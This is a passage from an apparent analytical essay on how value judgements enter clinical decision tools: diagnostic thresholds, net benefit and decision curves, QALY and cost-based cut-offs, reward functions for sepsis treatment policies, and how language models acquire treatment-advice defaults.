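Developers who don't want to estimate B and H often choose the cut-off that produces the fewest errors or scores best on some other statistical measure. De Graaf, Postmus and Buskens complained to a meeting on medical decision making that people almost always choose cut-offs for diagnostic tests without considering the costs and health effects that follow.

An example by Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, shows how much this can matter. They assign 95 points of cost to a missed disease, 15 to a disease that doctors detect and treat, 5 to an unnecessary intervention and 0 to correctly leaving someone alone. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, which gives a threshold of 5 / 85, or about 6%. Their model makes the fewest errors at a threshold of 31%. About 41% of the patients have the disease,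 so the error rates that Wynants and colleagues report work out as follows for every 1,000 patients:

| Threshold | Missed disease | Unnecessary interventions | All errors | Total cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | about 7,960 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | about 10,530 |

The more accurate threshold makes 100 fewer errors but loses about a third more points, because it replaces less harmful errors with more harmful ones. Choosing it still involves a value judgement. A threshold of 31% would be right if an unnecessary intervention lost 36 points instead of 5, so a developer who picks it for its accuracy is treating unnecessary interventions as about seven times as bad as they are in this example.

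Another approach infers the threshold from what doctors already do. In *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) used doctors' decisions about prescribing cholesterol-lowering statins to people at different levels of ten-year cardiovascular risk. The resulting reference threshold reflects real practice and whatever shaped it, averaged over many doctors and patients. Those influences may include habit, time pressure and doctors' own feelings about side effects.

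That is a weakness if doctors misjudge what patients want. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians' valuations tend to differ from patients', and that patients' valuations ultimately matter more. *Omics-Based Sperm-Retrieval Prediction in Non-Obstructive Azoospermia*, a review of tests for men whose semen contains no sperm, cites a Canadian survey of 22 patients and 17 urologists. The patients generally required larger gains in fertility than the urologists assumed. The survey is too small to measure the gap well, but a threshold inferred from those urologists' decisions would include their error, and more data on their decisions would not reveal it.

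### Net benefit and decision curves

Researchers who compare prediction models need a measure of how much good each one does at a given threshold. The usual measure is net benefit. For n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

A true positive is a patient with the disease whom the model flags for treatment, and a false positive is a patient without the disease whom it flags. The last factor equals H / B, so the formula subtracts false positives from true positives, weighting each false positive by the ratio that the threshold implies. Net benefit does not involve money and is unrelated to net monetary benefit, despite the similar name.

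Imagine a test that flags 300 people in every 1,000, made up of 90 of the 100 who have a disease and 210 of the 900 who do not. Its net benefit depends on the threshold of the people using it:

| Threshold | Use the test | Treat everyone | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 4.8% | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0 |
| 16.7% | 0.048 | −0.080 | 0 |

Treating everyone without testing is better for people who barely mind unnecessary treatment, because the test would miss ten patients. The test is worthwhile for the other two groups. Multiplying net benefit by B converts it into QALYs, so at a threshold of 4.8% and a B of 0.40, the test gains about 0.032 QALY per person.

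Decision curve analysis repeats this calculation for a range of thresholds and plots the results alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating nobody. The standard criterion is that a model is clinically useful at the thresholds where its curve lies above both of the others. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma* uses this criterion to test a model that predicts whether liver cancer will return after a transplant.

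A small difference in net benefit is easier for a clinic to understand when it is converted into a number of avoided visits. *Predicting the Need to Visit a Dentist in Young to Middle-Aged Adults* reports a test of a model on 2,024 people at a threshold of 33%. The model's net benefit was 0.354, compared with 0.284 for sending everyone to a dentist. Dividing the difference of 0.070 by the odds of 0.33 / 0.67 gives 0.14, so using the model would avoid about 14 unnecessary visits per 100 people without missing more of those who need one. The 33% threshold was chosen partly to make good use of dental services. Someone willing to make several unnecessary visits to avoid one untreated cavity has a lower threshold, so the figure of 14 doesn't apply to them.

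A model's advantage can also shrink as the threshold changes. In the study of COVID-19 patients, the researchers added a blood marker to an existing pneumonia score and rescaled net benefit so that 100% would mean finding every patient who needs intensive care with no false alerts. At a threshold of 20%, the combined model reached 27%, compared with 7% for the pneumonia score alone. At a threshold of 40%, the combined model fell to 4%. Whether the blood test is worth adding therefore depends on how many false alerts an intensive care unit will accept.

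Decision curve analysis leaves the choice of threshold to the user. The curve shows the net benefit at each threshold, but a patient still needs to decide how bad an unnecessary treatment would be for her before she can choose one. The formula also applies one threshold to the whole group. If half the patients would choose 4.8% and half 16.7%, no single point on the curve measures how well the model serves them together.

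Lorent and colleagues object that the thresholds in decision curves come from doctors, whereas utility weights can come from people who have lived with the condition. That is a fair criticism of how researchers often use the method, but the formula works just as well with a threshold supplied by the patient. The utility weights that Lorent and colleagues prefer are also averages over other patients, so they may not match her preferences either.

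### Thresholds derived from QALYs

Lorent and colleagues applied their alternative to the CAPRA score for prostate cancer. For each possible cut-off, they assigned one treatment to men below it and another to men above it. They then multiplied each group's average time before recurrence or death by one utility weight and the remaining time up to five years by a lower one. The best cut-off gives the most QALYs. This method replaces the single harm H with explicit estimates of how each treatment affects the length and quality of a man's life.

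The weights combined an average for people aged 60 with valuations of particular problems by men aged 60 and over. Before any recurrence, a year counted as 0.79 under monitoring, 0.76 after surgery and 0.72 after radiotherapy with hormones. The valuations did not cover monitoring, so the team assumed it reduces quality of life by 2%. They also assumed choosing monitoring over surgery shortens the average time to recurrence or death by 10% over five years.

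Among men with low or intermediate scores, operating on everyone gave an average of 42.4 months in full health. Using the conventional cut-off to assign low-risk men to monitoring gave 41.7, a loss of 70 months per 100 men. Among men with intermediate or high scores, giving everyone radiotherapy with hormones gave 41.6 months, and reserving it for high-risk men gave 39.6, a loss of 200 months per 100 men. No other cut-off did better than giving every man in the group the same treatment.

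The first result does not settle which option is better for an individual man. If about half the men in the first comparison fall below the cut-off, each man who has monitoring loses about 1.4 months on average. A man who dreads incontinence or impotence more than most might score life after surgery at 0.71 instead of 0.76, which would reduce the value of surgery by about 2.5 months over 50 months. Monitoring would then be better for him. The QALY calculation finds the best rule for men with average weights, but here that rule depends on a difference smaller than the ordinary variation between men.

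QALY models can also calculate the total for each patient instead of finding one cut-off for a group. Mark Eckman and colleagues built such a tool for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm in which clots can form in the heart and cause a stroke. Anticoagulant drugs prevent many of these strokes but make serious bleeding more likely. Because the tool projects QALYs for the individual patient, it can account for both risks, which a fixed cut-off on stroke risk cannot do.

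In a hypothetical case, an anticoagulant would lower a patient's yearly risk of stroke from 1% to 0.4% and raise her yearly risk of a major bleed by one percentage point. If a stroke reduces her expected QALYs by 3 and a major bleed reduces them by 1, the drug gains her 0.006 × 3 = 0.018 QALY a year and loses her 0.01, a net gain of 0.008. If her risk of bleeding rose by two points instead of one, she would lose 0.02 and do better without the drug. The recommendation can therefore differ between patients who have the same risk of stroke.

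These numbers reflect her own risks, but the losses of 3 and 1 may still be averages. If she finds daily tablets and the worry about bleeding as bad as losing 0.01 QALY a year, which is under four days, the first calculation changes sign. If a screen displays "your expected QALYs", she may have little reason to suspect that some of the values are other people's.

### Adding the cost of treatment

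So far every QALY has belonged to the patient. If the tool also counts the cost of treatment, it answers a different question.

In the earlier example, the tool used average values and the patient's risk was 10%. If she shares those values, she stands to gain 0.022 QALY from treatment. At £25,000 per QALY, the lower end of NICE's current range, that gain is worth £550. If the treatment costs £800, its net monetary benefit is −£250, and a tool that maximises net monetary benefit would recommend against it, even though she would be better off with it.

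Cost raises the threshold. With a cost c per treated patient and a spending limit L per QALY, treatment has a positive net monetary benefit when

p > (H + c / L) / (B + H)

Here c / L is 800 / 25,000, or 0.032 QALY, so the threshold rises from 4.8% to 12.4% (0.052 / 0.42). Every patient with a risk between these two thresholds would gain from the treatment but would not get it.

The treatment is withheld because of its opportunity cost. If £800 buys 0.032 QALY elsewhere in the health service, treating this patient loses 0.010 QALY in total. The 12.4% threshold is a rule about total benefit, and it may be sensible for a public service if the spending limit matches what the money would achieve elsewhere. But it isn't advice about what is good for her. A doctor who reads "treatment not recommended" can't tell whether the treatment would harm this patient or merely cost too much, and may present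 a judgement about cost as one about harm.

The tool can also make the opposite error. Suppose a treatment saves the hospital £1,000 but would leave the patient with the higher H 0.032 QALY worse off. Her loss is worth £800, so the net monetary benefit is +£200 and the tool recommends the treatment, even though it makes her worse off by her own values and she has the right to refuse it.

Such a tool also cannot just accept each patient's own values. A patient with a 10% risk who did not mind the side effects would have an H of zero and an expected gain of 0.040 QALY, worth £1,000, so the £800 treatment would pass the threshold. Her answer about side effects would decide whether the service spends £800 on her. As with the donor organ, patients would benefit from reporting a larger gain.

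A tool could avoid the confusion by showing both thresholds. The patient with average values would see that treatment is worthwhile for her above 4.8% and that the health service pays for it above 12.4%. She could then accept the limit, appeal against it or pay for the treatment herself.

Researchers have started to build cost into cut-offs deliberately. Parsons, Blythe and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating economic considerations into cutpoint selection may help align clinical decision support*, proposed choosing the cut-off with the highest expected net monetary benefit. They tested this in simulations of readmission to intensive care and falls on the ward, using costs and treatment effects from earlier studies. In the scenarios the team thought might be realistic, these events were rare (2.5% and 3.6% of patients, respectively), and the simulated models predicted them only moderately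 well. The new method was the best or close to the best in those scenarios, and it stayed reliable when the predicted risks were somewhat wrong.

It is not very surprising that a method designed to maximise net monetary benefit achieves more of it than methods designed for something else. The finding is useful because it shows hospitals how much of that benefit they lose by choosing cut-offs for accuracy. The simulations include no patients who object to an intervention, so they can't show how often the method would override someone's preferences.

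*Using risk prediction models to inform personalized, cost-effective treatment recommendations* applies a similar approach to choosing between two drug regimens in Moldova for tuberculosis resistant to rifampicin, a standard antibiotic. The calculation includes each regimen's cost, toxicity and effectiveness. Two ways of combining predicted risk with these consequences gave higher net monetary benefit across the population than did standard care, a 50% cut-off, or a cut-off chosen for accuracy. The recommendations are personalised in that they use each patient's predicted risk, but their objective is the benefit to the population.

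### Harm to other patients

An unnecessary treatment may also harm people other than the patient, even when money is not a constraint. Antibiotics are the clearest case, because each course gives resistant bacteria an advantage, and those bacteria may infect someone else.

Oonsivilai, Mo and colleagues (2018), in *Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing*, studied 243 children with bloodstream infections at a hospital in Cambodia. Laboratory tests take three or four days to identify the bacteria and the drugs that kill them, and a child with sepsis can't wait that long for treatment. The team trained a model on 35 facts about each child, such as age, weight and time since admission, to predict whether the infection would resist ceftriaxone, the antibiotic the hospital most often used first. If the predicted risk of resistance was above a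 threshold, the child would receive a stronger reserve drug, usually a carbapenem.

At a threshold of 21%, the model identified all 15 resistant infections among 48 children whose records were held out of training. It also flagged 14 of the 33 children whom ceftriaxone would have cured. Many parents thinking only of their own child would choose an even lower threshold, since an unnecessary carbapenem does little harm compared with untreated sepsis. The main reason to set a higher one is to protect future patients.

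The team could not measure that future harm, so they worked backwards from a threshold of 21%, which they took to be clinically reasonable. Given the costs of treatment and a conventional value per QALY, this threshold implied that the hospital would pay $200 to avoid one unnecessary course of a carbapenem. Stating the figure lets doctors and parents dispute a judgement that was previously hidden, though the calculation does not show that $200 is correct. The team also published a web application in which users can change the assumptions and see how the threshold changes.

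The test included only 15 resistant infections, so the perfect detection rate could easily be luck. The model was also overconfident. Its predicted probabilities did not match how often resistance occurred, and the usual statistical corrections did not fix this. Such errors change the effective threshold. If 30% of children with a predicted risk of 21% actually have resistant infections, then a cut-off of 21% is in effect a cut-off of 30%, and the hospital is making a different trade-off from the one it intended.

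### An explicit cost table for heart failure

Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, set out the values in their tool more openly than most developers do. They used the records of 30,021 patients in western Sweden who were first diagnosed with heart failure in hospital and then discharged, 22% of whom died within a year. The model predicts which patients will die in that time, so that staff can offer them home care instead of further hospital stays. It was fairly good at separating patients who died from those who survived (0.804, on the scale where the CAPRA score reached 0.73).

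The clinicians in the project agreed on a cost for every combination of decision and outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1 where negative numbers are benefits. There is one set of costs for quality of life and one for the healthcare system. Each has a part for the treatment and a part for any error in prediction. Adding the parts gives:

| Patient and decision | Quality of life | Healthcare system |
|---|---|---|
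| Dies within a year, home care | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Dies within a year, standard care | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Survives the year, home care | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Survives the year, standard care | 0 | 0 |

On both sets of costs, home care scores better than standard care for patients who die and for patients who survive. H in the threshold formula is therefore negative, so no predicted risk is too low for home care. If the costs simply add up, as the description of the method suggests, the table favours offering home care to all 30,021 patients, whatever the prediction model's output. Yu, Dippel and colleagues set their threshold by the F1 score, a statistical measure of accuracy that weights false positives and false negatives equally, but their cost table gives the two errors very different weights.

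The team offer the table as an illustration, and other users can replace it. Publishing the values is still useful because a reader can find an implication like this one by adding up a few numbers. If the designers had reported only a cut-off, nobody outside the project could have noticed that implication.

The tool then uses four prompts to a language model, GPT-4.1, to explain the prediction and the costs for each patient. The listed inputs include the patient's clinical profile and the cost figures but not her preferences. The explanation can therefore be fluent and specific to her even though the number for her quality of life comes from a table that clinicians agreed on for everyone. Some patients would rather be in hospital, where help is close, and for them the −1.0 for home care has the wrong sign. Three clinicians, one of whom had helped to develop the method, reviewed the explanations.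 They responded well to the system but wanted better technical accuracy on its more speculative tasks. The team does not describe any patients taking part in the review.

### The argument against a fixed threshold

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kathleen Creel, with two colleagues, argued in 2022 that developers should not build a fixed threshold into diagnostic software. In their example, breast screening software estimates the probability of cancer, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the clinic recalls the woman for a biopsy. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but leads to more biopsies on healthy women. Setting it therefore requires a judgement about how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy, and a programmer who sets one threshold for everybody makes that judgement without asking the women affected.

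Creel and her colleagues recommend two alternatives. The software can show the probability to a clinician who knows the woman's values and decides with her, or it can use a profile of her values and attitude to risk to calculate a recommendation, which a clinician then accepts or overturns. In both cases, somebody asks about her values before anyone acts on the image. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article from the institute where Creel was a fellow, describes the group as favouring only the first option because the second leaves out the doctor's judgement, but in the group's own account both options include the doctor.

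Birch, Creel and their colleagues also surveyed American patient advocacy groups. Most respondents accepted AI only alongside a human reader, and most worried that a reader or a program might hide uncertainty about their scan or resolve it without considering their preferences. For these patients, then, human oversight alone was not enough, since a human reader can also ignore their values. Members of advocacy groups have probably thought about such questions more than the average patient has, so the survey doesn't show how many patients want to set a threshold themselves.

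Radiologists have always applied thresholds, usually without stating them, when deciding which women to recall and which to reassure. The objection to thresholds therefore applies to ordinary practice as much as to software, and software has the advantage that people can read and change its threshold.

Adjusting the threshold to a patient's values is harder than the argument suggests. The proposed profile would come from a questionnaire like those that investment advisers use. It might ask a woman whether she agrees that she would rather risk surgical complications from treating a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. Her agreement shows the direction of her preference but not its strength. To get a threshold, the developer has to decide whether "strongly agree" means 2% or 5%, and so makes the value judgement that the questionnaire was meant to remove. Asking how many unnecessary biopsies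 she would accept to find one cancer is closer to what the formula needs. If she answers 20, her threshold is 1 / 21, or 4.8%.

Even specialists' intuitions about percentages are a poor guide here. Stanford HAI suggests a threshold of 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment. By the formula, a 90% threshold implies that an unnecessary follow-up is nine times as bad as catching the disease is good. Few people could believe that about a biopsy and a cancer. The 70% that Birch, Creel and their colleagues use as an example of a built-in cut-off implies a ratio of more than two to one. Both figures are only illustrations, but they show how easily people confuse how sure they should be with which error is worse. A patient who chose 90% because she wanted the doctor to be fairly sure would be setting a threshold that doesn't match her preferences.

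### The case for a default

Even the critics accept that a default threshold is necessary, because some patients have no settled preference and others prefer not to give one. A default is also needed for unconscious patients, who can't answer a questionnaire. Answers can change with the wording of the questions, and many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, the discovery of a disease that would never have harmed them. A hospital can also check a tool's error rates more easily if it has one threshold instead of thousands. And if each patient's threshold depended on how well her doctor explained the question, patients with the same values could receive different care.

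These reasons justify having a default, but not hiding it or refusing to change it. A clinic doesn't need to question everyone. If reasonable patients put H between 0.005 and 0.08 QALY, and B is 0.40, their thresholds run from 1.2% to 16.7%. A patient with a risk of 0.5% or 30% gets the same advice whatever she answers. The clinic can apply the default outside this range and question only the patients inside it, whose answers could change the decision. If the predicted risk is uncertain, for example because the developers had few or unrepresentative records, the clinic should widen the range to match.

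A patient's choice of threshold can also affect other people. A patient who wants a higher threshold than the default is declining care, which takes nothing from others in the antibiotic and biopsy examples and may free a place for someone else. A patient who wants a lower threshold is asking for more tests or treatment than the default provides, and where appointments, money or effective antibiotics are short, someone else may go without. A clinic can always grant a request for less care on the patient's word, but it can do the same for a request for more care only when the extra care takes nothing from others. Otherwise it has to weigh the request against other patients' claims.

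## Reward functions in treatment policies learned from patient records

A treatment threshold applies to one decision at a time, but patients in intensive care need dozens of linked decisions, each of which affects the patient's condition at the next. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the usual example. Doctors give fluids into a vein to raise blood pressure and, if that is not enough, add vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the severe form, die in hospital, and specialists still dispute how to balance the two treatments. Researchers have therefore often used sepsis to test programs that learn a treatment policy from patient records.

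### Learning from past patients

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. Yu and colleagues describe the reward function as a measure of how desirable each state is, so it plays the same role as utilities in decision analysis.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, use a typical design. The state is a list of 48 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and urine output, which the program updates every four hours. The action is one of five levels of fluid combined with one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions. The records cover up to 72 hours of each patient's stay, or 18 steps. Each step brings a reward r, and the program tries to maximise the return, which is the sum

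return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 (here 0.99), so later rewards count for a little less. Even this involves a value judgement, because it makes postponing death a gain even if the patient is unconscious throughout. If death brings a reward of −100, a death at step 10 counts as about −90, and a death 32 hours later, at step 18, counts as about −83.

For each state and action, the program estimates the expected return, written Q:

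Q(state, action) = average of [reward + γ × highest Q in the next state]

The algorithm starts with rough estimates of Q, the value of taking each action in each state, and corrects them as it works through the records. When a patient dies, the estimate for her last state and action falls, which then lowers the estimates for the steps that led there. The finished policy chooses the action with the highest Q in each state.

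A program cannot be allowed to try out bad doses on patients, so it has to learn from decisions that doctors have already made. It therefore has little evidence about doses they rarely gave, and one patient who happened to survive could make an unusual dose look excellent. Tan and colleagues use a common safeguard, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records. This makes the policy safer but also keeps it close to past practice, whatever the reward. The policy can also choose only from a list of 25 actions, which does not include asking the patient what she wants or changing to comfort care.

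### Survival as the only goal

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2018. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) report in *MEDR* that its reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if she dies. This reward is easy to calculate from records, but it is the same for a patient who walks home as for one who will depend on a ventilator for the rest of her life.

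In an invented example, a program has to choose between two policies. With policy 1, 80% of patients survive, and 30% of the survivors depend on a ventilator. With policy 2, 78% survive, and only 5% of the survivors depend on one. Leaving out the discount, the returns are:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives without a ventilator | 56% | 74.1% |
| Survives dependent on a ventilator | 24% | 3.9% |
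| Dies | 20% | 22% |
| Return if all survival scores +100 | 80 − 20 = 60 | 78 − 22 = 56 |
| Return if dependent survival scores 0 | 56 − 20 = 36 | 74.1 − 22 = 52.1 |

The program picks policy 1. A patient who would score life on a ventilator at 0, halfway between death and independent survival, does much better with policy 2, which gives her a return of 52.1 rather than 36. Policy 2 is also better for patients with milder views. If v is a patient's score for life on a ventilator, the return is 36 + 0.24v under policy 1 and 52.1 + 0.039v under policy 2, so policy 2 is better whenever v is below about 80. On a scale where death is 0 and independent survival is 1, that is a utility weight of 0.90.

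The survival reward therefore gives ventilator dependence a utility weight of 1. Some patients would agree with that weight, and replacing it with a public average of, say, 0.6 would give them the wrong policy instead. A value-flexible tool would have to take the weight from the patient, or from her family if she is too ill to give one.

### Testing a policy that nobody has used

The 2018 paper reported that the AI Clinician's policy had a higher estimated return than the doctors' decisions, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the system would have recommended. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, present the system as a demonstration that reinforcement learning could make useful recommendations. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023)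 cites an estimate that models like this could reduce mortality from about 13% to about 5%.

Comparing patients by how closely their treatment matched the policy can mislead, because doctors choose doses according to how ill people are. Suppose a worthless policy recommends low doses for everybody. Doctors give low doses mainly to patients with mild illness, most of whom survive. Patients whose treatment matched the policy would then survive more often, although following it would have saved nobody. An earlier sepsis model by Raghu and colleagues relied on the same kind of comparison, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*. Researchers can adjust for the severity shown in the records, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside but didn't record.

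A check by Tan and colleagues suggests that this problem can be large. They also tested a policy that picks doses at random. After they adjusted for age, organ failure and four other measures of illness, patients whose treatment was one standard deviation further from the random doses still came out of shock about 4.2 hours sooner. Random doses contain no information about good care, so the likely explanation is that many patients received little or no drug, which is far from the average random dose, and that these patients were less ill in ways the adjustment missed. Tan and colleagues call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, but 4.2 hours is hard to dismiss when the corresponding figure for their own policy, whose recommendations were associated with faster recovery, was 7.8 hours.

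The other common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to past patients whose doctors made the decisions that the new policy would have made. Very few patients meet this condition over a long course of treatment. If a policy has an independent 50% chance of matching the doctor's decision at each of 18 steps, it will match every decision for about one patient in 262,144, and Tan and colleagues had only 25,370 stays. Evaluators can modify the policy so that it sometimes makes other choices, but a handful of patients may still largely determine the estimate.

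Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, say the field faces a "severe evaluation challenge", both in judging treatments while a program learns and in judging the finished policy. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* calls the effect of treatment on individual outcomes in sepsis "largely unknowable". The AI Clinician's results therefore don't establish that its advice would save lives. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) both study the separate question of how doctors respond to such advice.

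### Rewards written by a language model

A reward that comes only at the end also makes learning difficult. A robust patient may survive poor care and a very ill one may die despite good care, so it is hard to determine from the outcome which decisions mattered. Xu and colleagues try to solve this with medR, in which a language model writes a reward function that scores every hour of treatment.

The language model first reads a statistical summary of the records and picks the measurements that best indicate the patient's condition. It does this several times, the most frequent choices win, and clinicians check the list. The published sample for sepsis uses an organ failure score, two blood tests, urine output, blood pressure and heart rate. The model then writes computer code for a health score Φ and a cost for each dose:

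reward = γ × Φ(next hour) − Φ(this hour) − λ × dose cost

The design has three aims. "Survival" means that the health score rises as measurements move towards their healthy ranges. "Confidence" means that an old measurement counts for less than a recent one. "Competence" means that the penalty grows with the dose, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The model writes many candidate rewards, and the team tests each one on past patients. A good candidate gives higher totals to patients who survived with stable organs, who had more recent measurements, or who improved with less treatment. The team keeps the candidate that best balances these three targets. For sepsis, its correlations with them were 0.68, 0.57 and 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. The team uses actual survival only to choose between rewards, not as part of the reward itself.

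Adding up the formula over a whole stay shows what the policy maximises. Each hour's health score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel except the first and last:

return = γᵀ × Φ(last hour) − Φ(first hour) − λ × total discounted dose cost

where T is the number of hours. Two patients who begin and end with the same measurements, at the same times and after the same doses, get the same return, even if one of them was far sicker in between. Many patients would care about that difference. The dose cost is also a judgement about burden. In the sepsis sample, the highest level of both drugs costs 0.5 an hour before λ is applied, while a perfect blood pressure reading scores 1. Xu and colleagues describe their rewards as personalised to diseases and groups of patients, but the program observes only physiology, doses and time. It has no input for what the patient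 thinks of the treatment or of the life it may leave her with.

The team tested medR on 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on continuous dialysis. They report policy values 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% better than those of the clinicians. These percentages do not refer to deaths. To compare policies, the team used importance sampling with yet another reward, written by a different language model. For sepsis the values were:

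| Policy | Estimated value (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 |
| Trained on survival alone | −45.3 |
| Trained on the organ failure score | −13.1 |
| Trained with medR | −12.4 |

A simple reward based on organ failure also produced most of the improvement, and the uncertainty ranges of the last two results overlap. For dialysis, medR scored −34.7 and the survival reward scored −35.0, both with very wide uncertainty ranges. The sepsis result does suggest that scoring each step produces a different policy from scoring survival alone. Whether the new policy is better for patients depends on whether they would accept the reward used for the comparison.

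### Rewards learned from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues reasonably object that survival rewards treat all survivors alike, so they learned the reward from discharge summaries, in which doctors describe how a patient's stay went. A language model read each summary and graded the stay from 1 to 5. The team then paired patients with different grades and trained a second program to give higher total reward to the patient with the better grade. They gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in grades and to summaries with more information about the treatment of sepsis.

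The new reward was more closely related than a survival reward to several aspects of recovery. The figures are rank correlations, on which 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Outcome | Reward from summaries | Survival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | −0.57 | −0.64 |
| Days alive without organ support, first week | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Time until shock ends | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Amount of vasopressor | −0.30 | −0.15 |
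| Amount of fluid | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Independence of discharge destination | 0.59 | 0.41 |

In 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, the correlation with days without organ support was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the survival reward. The survival reward again tracked death more closely. The 0.59 for discharge destination is less impressive than it looks, because many of the summaries the language model graded included the destination.

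The grades reflect strong views about what a good outcome is. The instructions assign 1 to a sudden death, especially one that doctors might have prevented, 2 to a death after a long decline, and 3 to survival with permanent dependence on machines. Under the instructions, a move to hospice or a decision not to escalate treatment also "strongly favors" a 3. Grades 4 and 5 are for partial and good recovery. So a patient who survives on a ventilator always ranks above one who dies, even if she would have refused that life. A slow death also ranks above a sudden one, though many people would rather die quickly. The separate scale for discharge destinations gives hospice a 0, the same as death in hospital, although someone with terminal cancer may have wanted hospice.

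Another problem is that the numbering makes every step between grades equal, so moving from 2 to 3 counts as much as moving from 4 to 5. A time trade-off would instead base the size of each step on the patient's own answers.

Three clinicians checked 150 of the summaries. Any two of them gave the same grade 74% of the time, and the language model matched a clinician 72% of the time, which is good evidence that the model grades as doctors do when they follow these instructions. No patients did any grading, and the discharge scale excludes people who left hospital against medical advice, who are among the patients most likely to have disagreed with their doctors.

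A reward learned from summaries depends on what their writers noticed and thought worth recording. If doctors write at length about kidney function and seldom mention nightmares or a lost job, the reward cannot account for them. Other programs infer a reward from what doctors did, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Yu and Huang use a version that also includes factors linked to mortality and indicators from treatment guidelines. The classical form of the method assumes that doctors' decisions were close to the best available. If a hospital kept patients on ventilators unless a family objected, and staff rarely raised the subject, the program would infer that life on a ventilator is worth a great deal to these patients, even though the data reflect only the hospital's routine.

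Good correlations with outcomes can't rule out such errors. Suppose that of 1,000 past patients, 200 died, 40 survived on ventilators and 760 recovered independently. One reward gives −100 for death and +100 for survival. A second differs only in giving 0 for the 40 dependent survivors. The ordinary correlation with death is −1 for the first reward and −0.97 for the second, so a researcher would probably judge them equally valid. Yet in the earlier example, policy 1 scores higher under the first reward and policy 2 scores higher under the second. The correlation barely changes because few past patients ended up dependent, but a patient's choice between those policies depends on how they value dependent survival.

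### Agents that pay for each question

All these programs take the patient's state as given. An agent that can ask questions might find out what she values, so it matters how its reward treats questions. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model to question simulated patients before choosing an action. Its tasks were to review repeat prescriptions, assess chest or abdominal pain, and adjust doses of a drug against blood clots. The reward was

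U(condition, action) − 0.03 × number of questions

where U is a table of utilities that the researchers wrote by hand. An action worth 0.90 after three questions therefore earns 0.81. The agent can ask whether a particular finding is present, such as a symptom or a sign of kidney trouble, and the simulator answers yes or no.

In the pain task, an ideal agent asks about 3.9 questions per case. Training on this reward raised the model's average score from 0.251 to 0.285 but cut its questions from 2.5 to 1.8 per case. Its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098, though only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so that fall could be chance. Prescription review, with seven high-risk cases, showed the same pattern. A model that had first learned from worked examples went from 2.8 questions to 1.3, while its average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431 and its high-risk score fell from 0.195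 to 0.032. Asking fewer questions improved the average but worsened results for the rare patients who needed more questions.

Murphy and Saenz then gave the agent extra reward during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the pain task, the average score rose to 0.313 and the high-risk score returned to 0.157, although the agent still asked only 2.1 questions.

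None of the available questions concerns the patient's values, and Murphy and Saenz state that their simulator does not model preferences. Adding such a question would not be enough, because U depends only on the patient's condition and the action, so no answer about her values could change the best action. The agent would lose 0.03 for asking and gain nothing, so training would teach it not to ask. The extra credit would not help either, since her answer reveals nothing about her clinical condition.

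The question is worth asking only if the utilities depend on the answer. In the two-policy example, dividing every score by 100 makes independent survival worth 1 and death −1. A patient who scores dependent survival at 0 gains 0.161 if her answer moves her from policy 1 to policy 2. If everyone else is content with policy 1, a question that carries a penalty of 0.03 is worth asking when more than about 19% of patients share her view. That penalty is very high, equivalent to a 1.5-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. If the designers made it equivalent to a tenth of a percentage point instead, the question would be worth asking even if only 1 patient in 80 shared her view.

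## The values in language models that give treatment advice

Patients and doctors now ask language models about treatment, and the models usually recommend one option over another. The models' priorities come from their training text, the people who rated their answers and the instructions they receive in use. Nobody has given these models a utility table, a treatment threshold or a clinical reward function.

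### How a default forms

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Yu and colleagues count choosing and filtering this text as the first point where values enter. The resulting model is fluent but may be unhelpful or harmful, so developers train it to imitate good answers written by contractors. Raters then rank several answers to the same question, and a second program learns from the rankings to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers use its predictions as the reward in further training.

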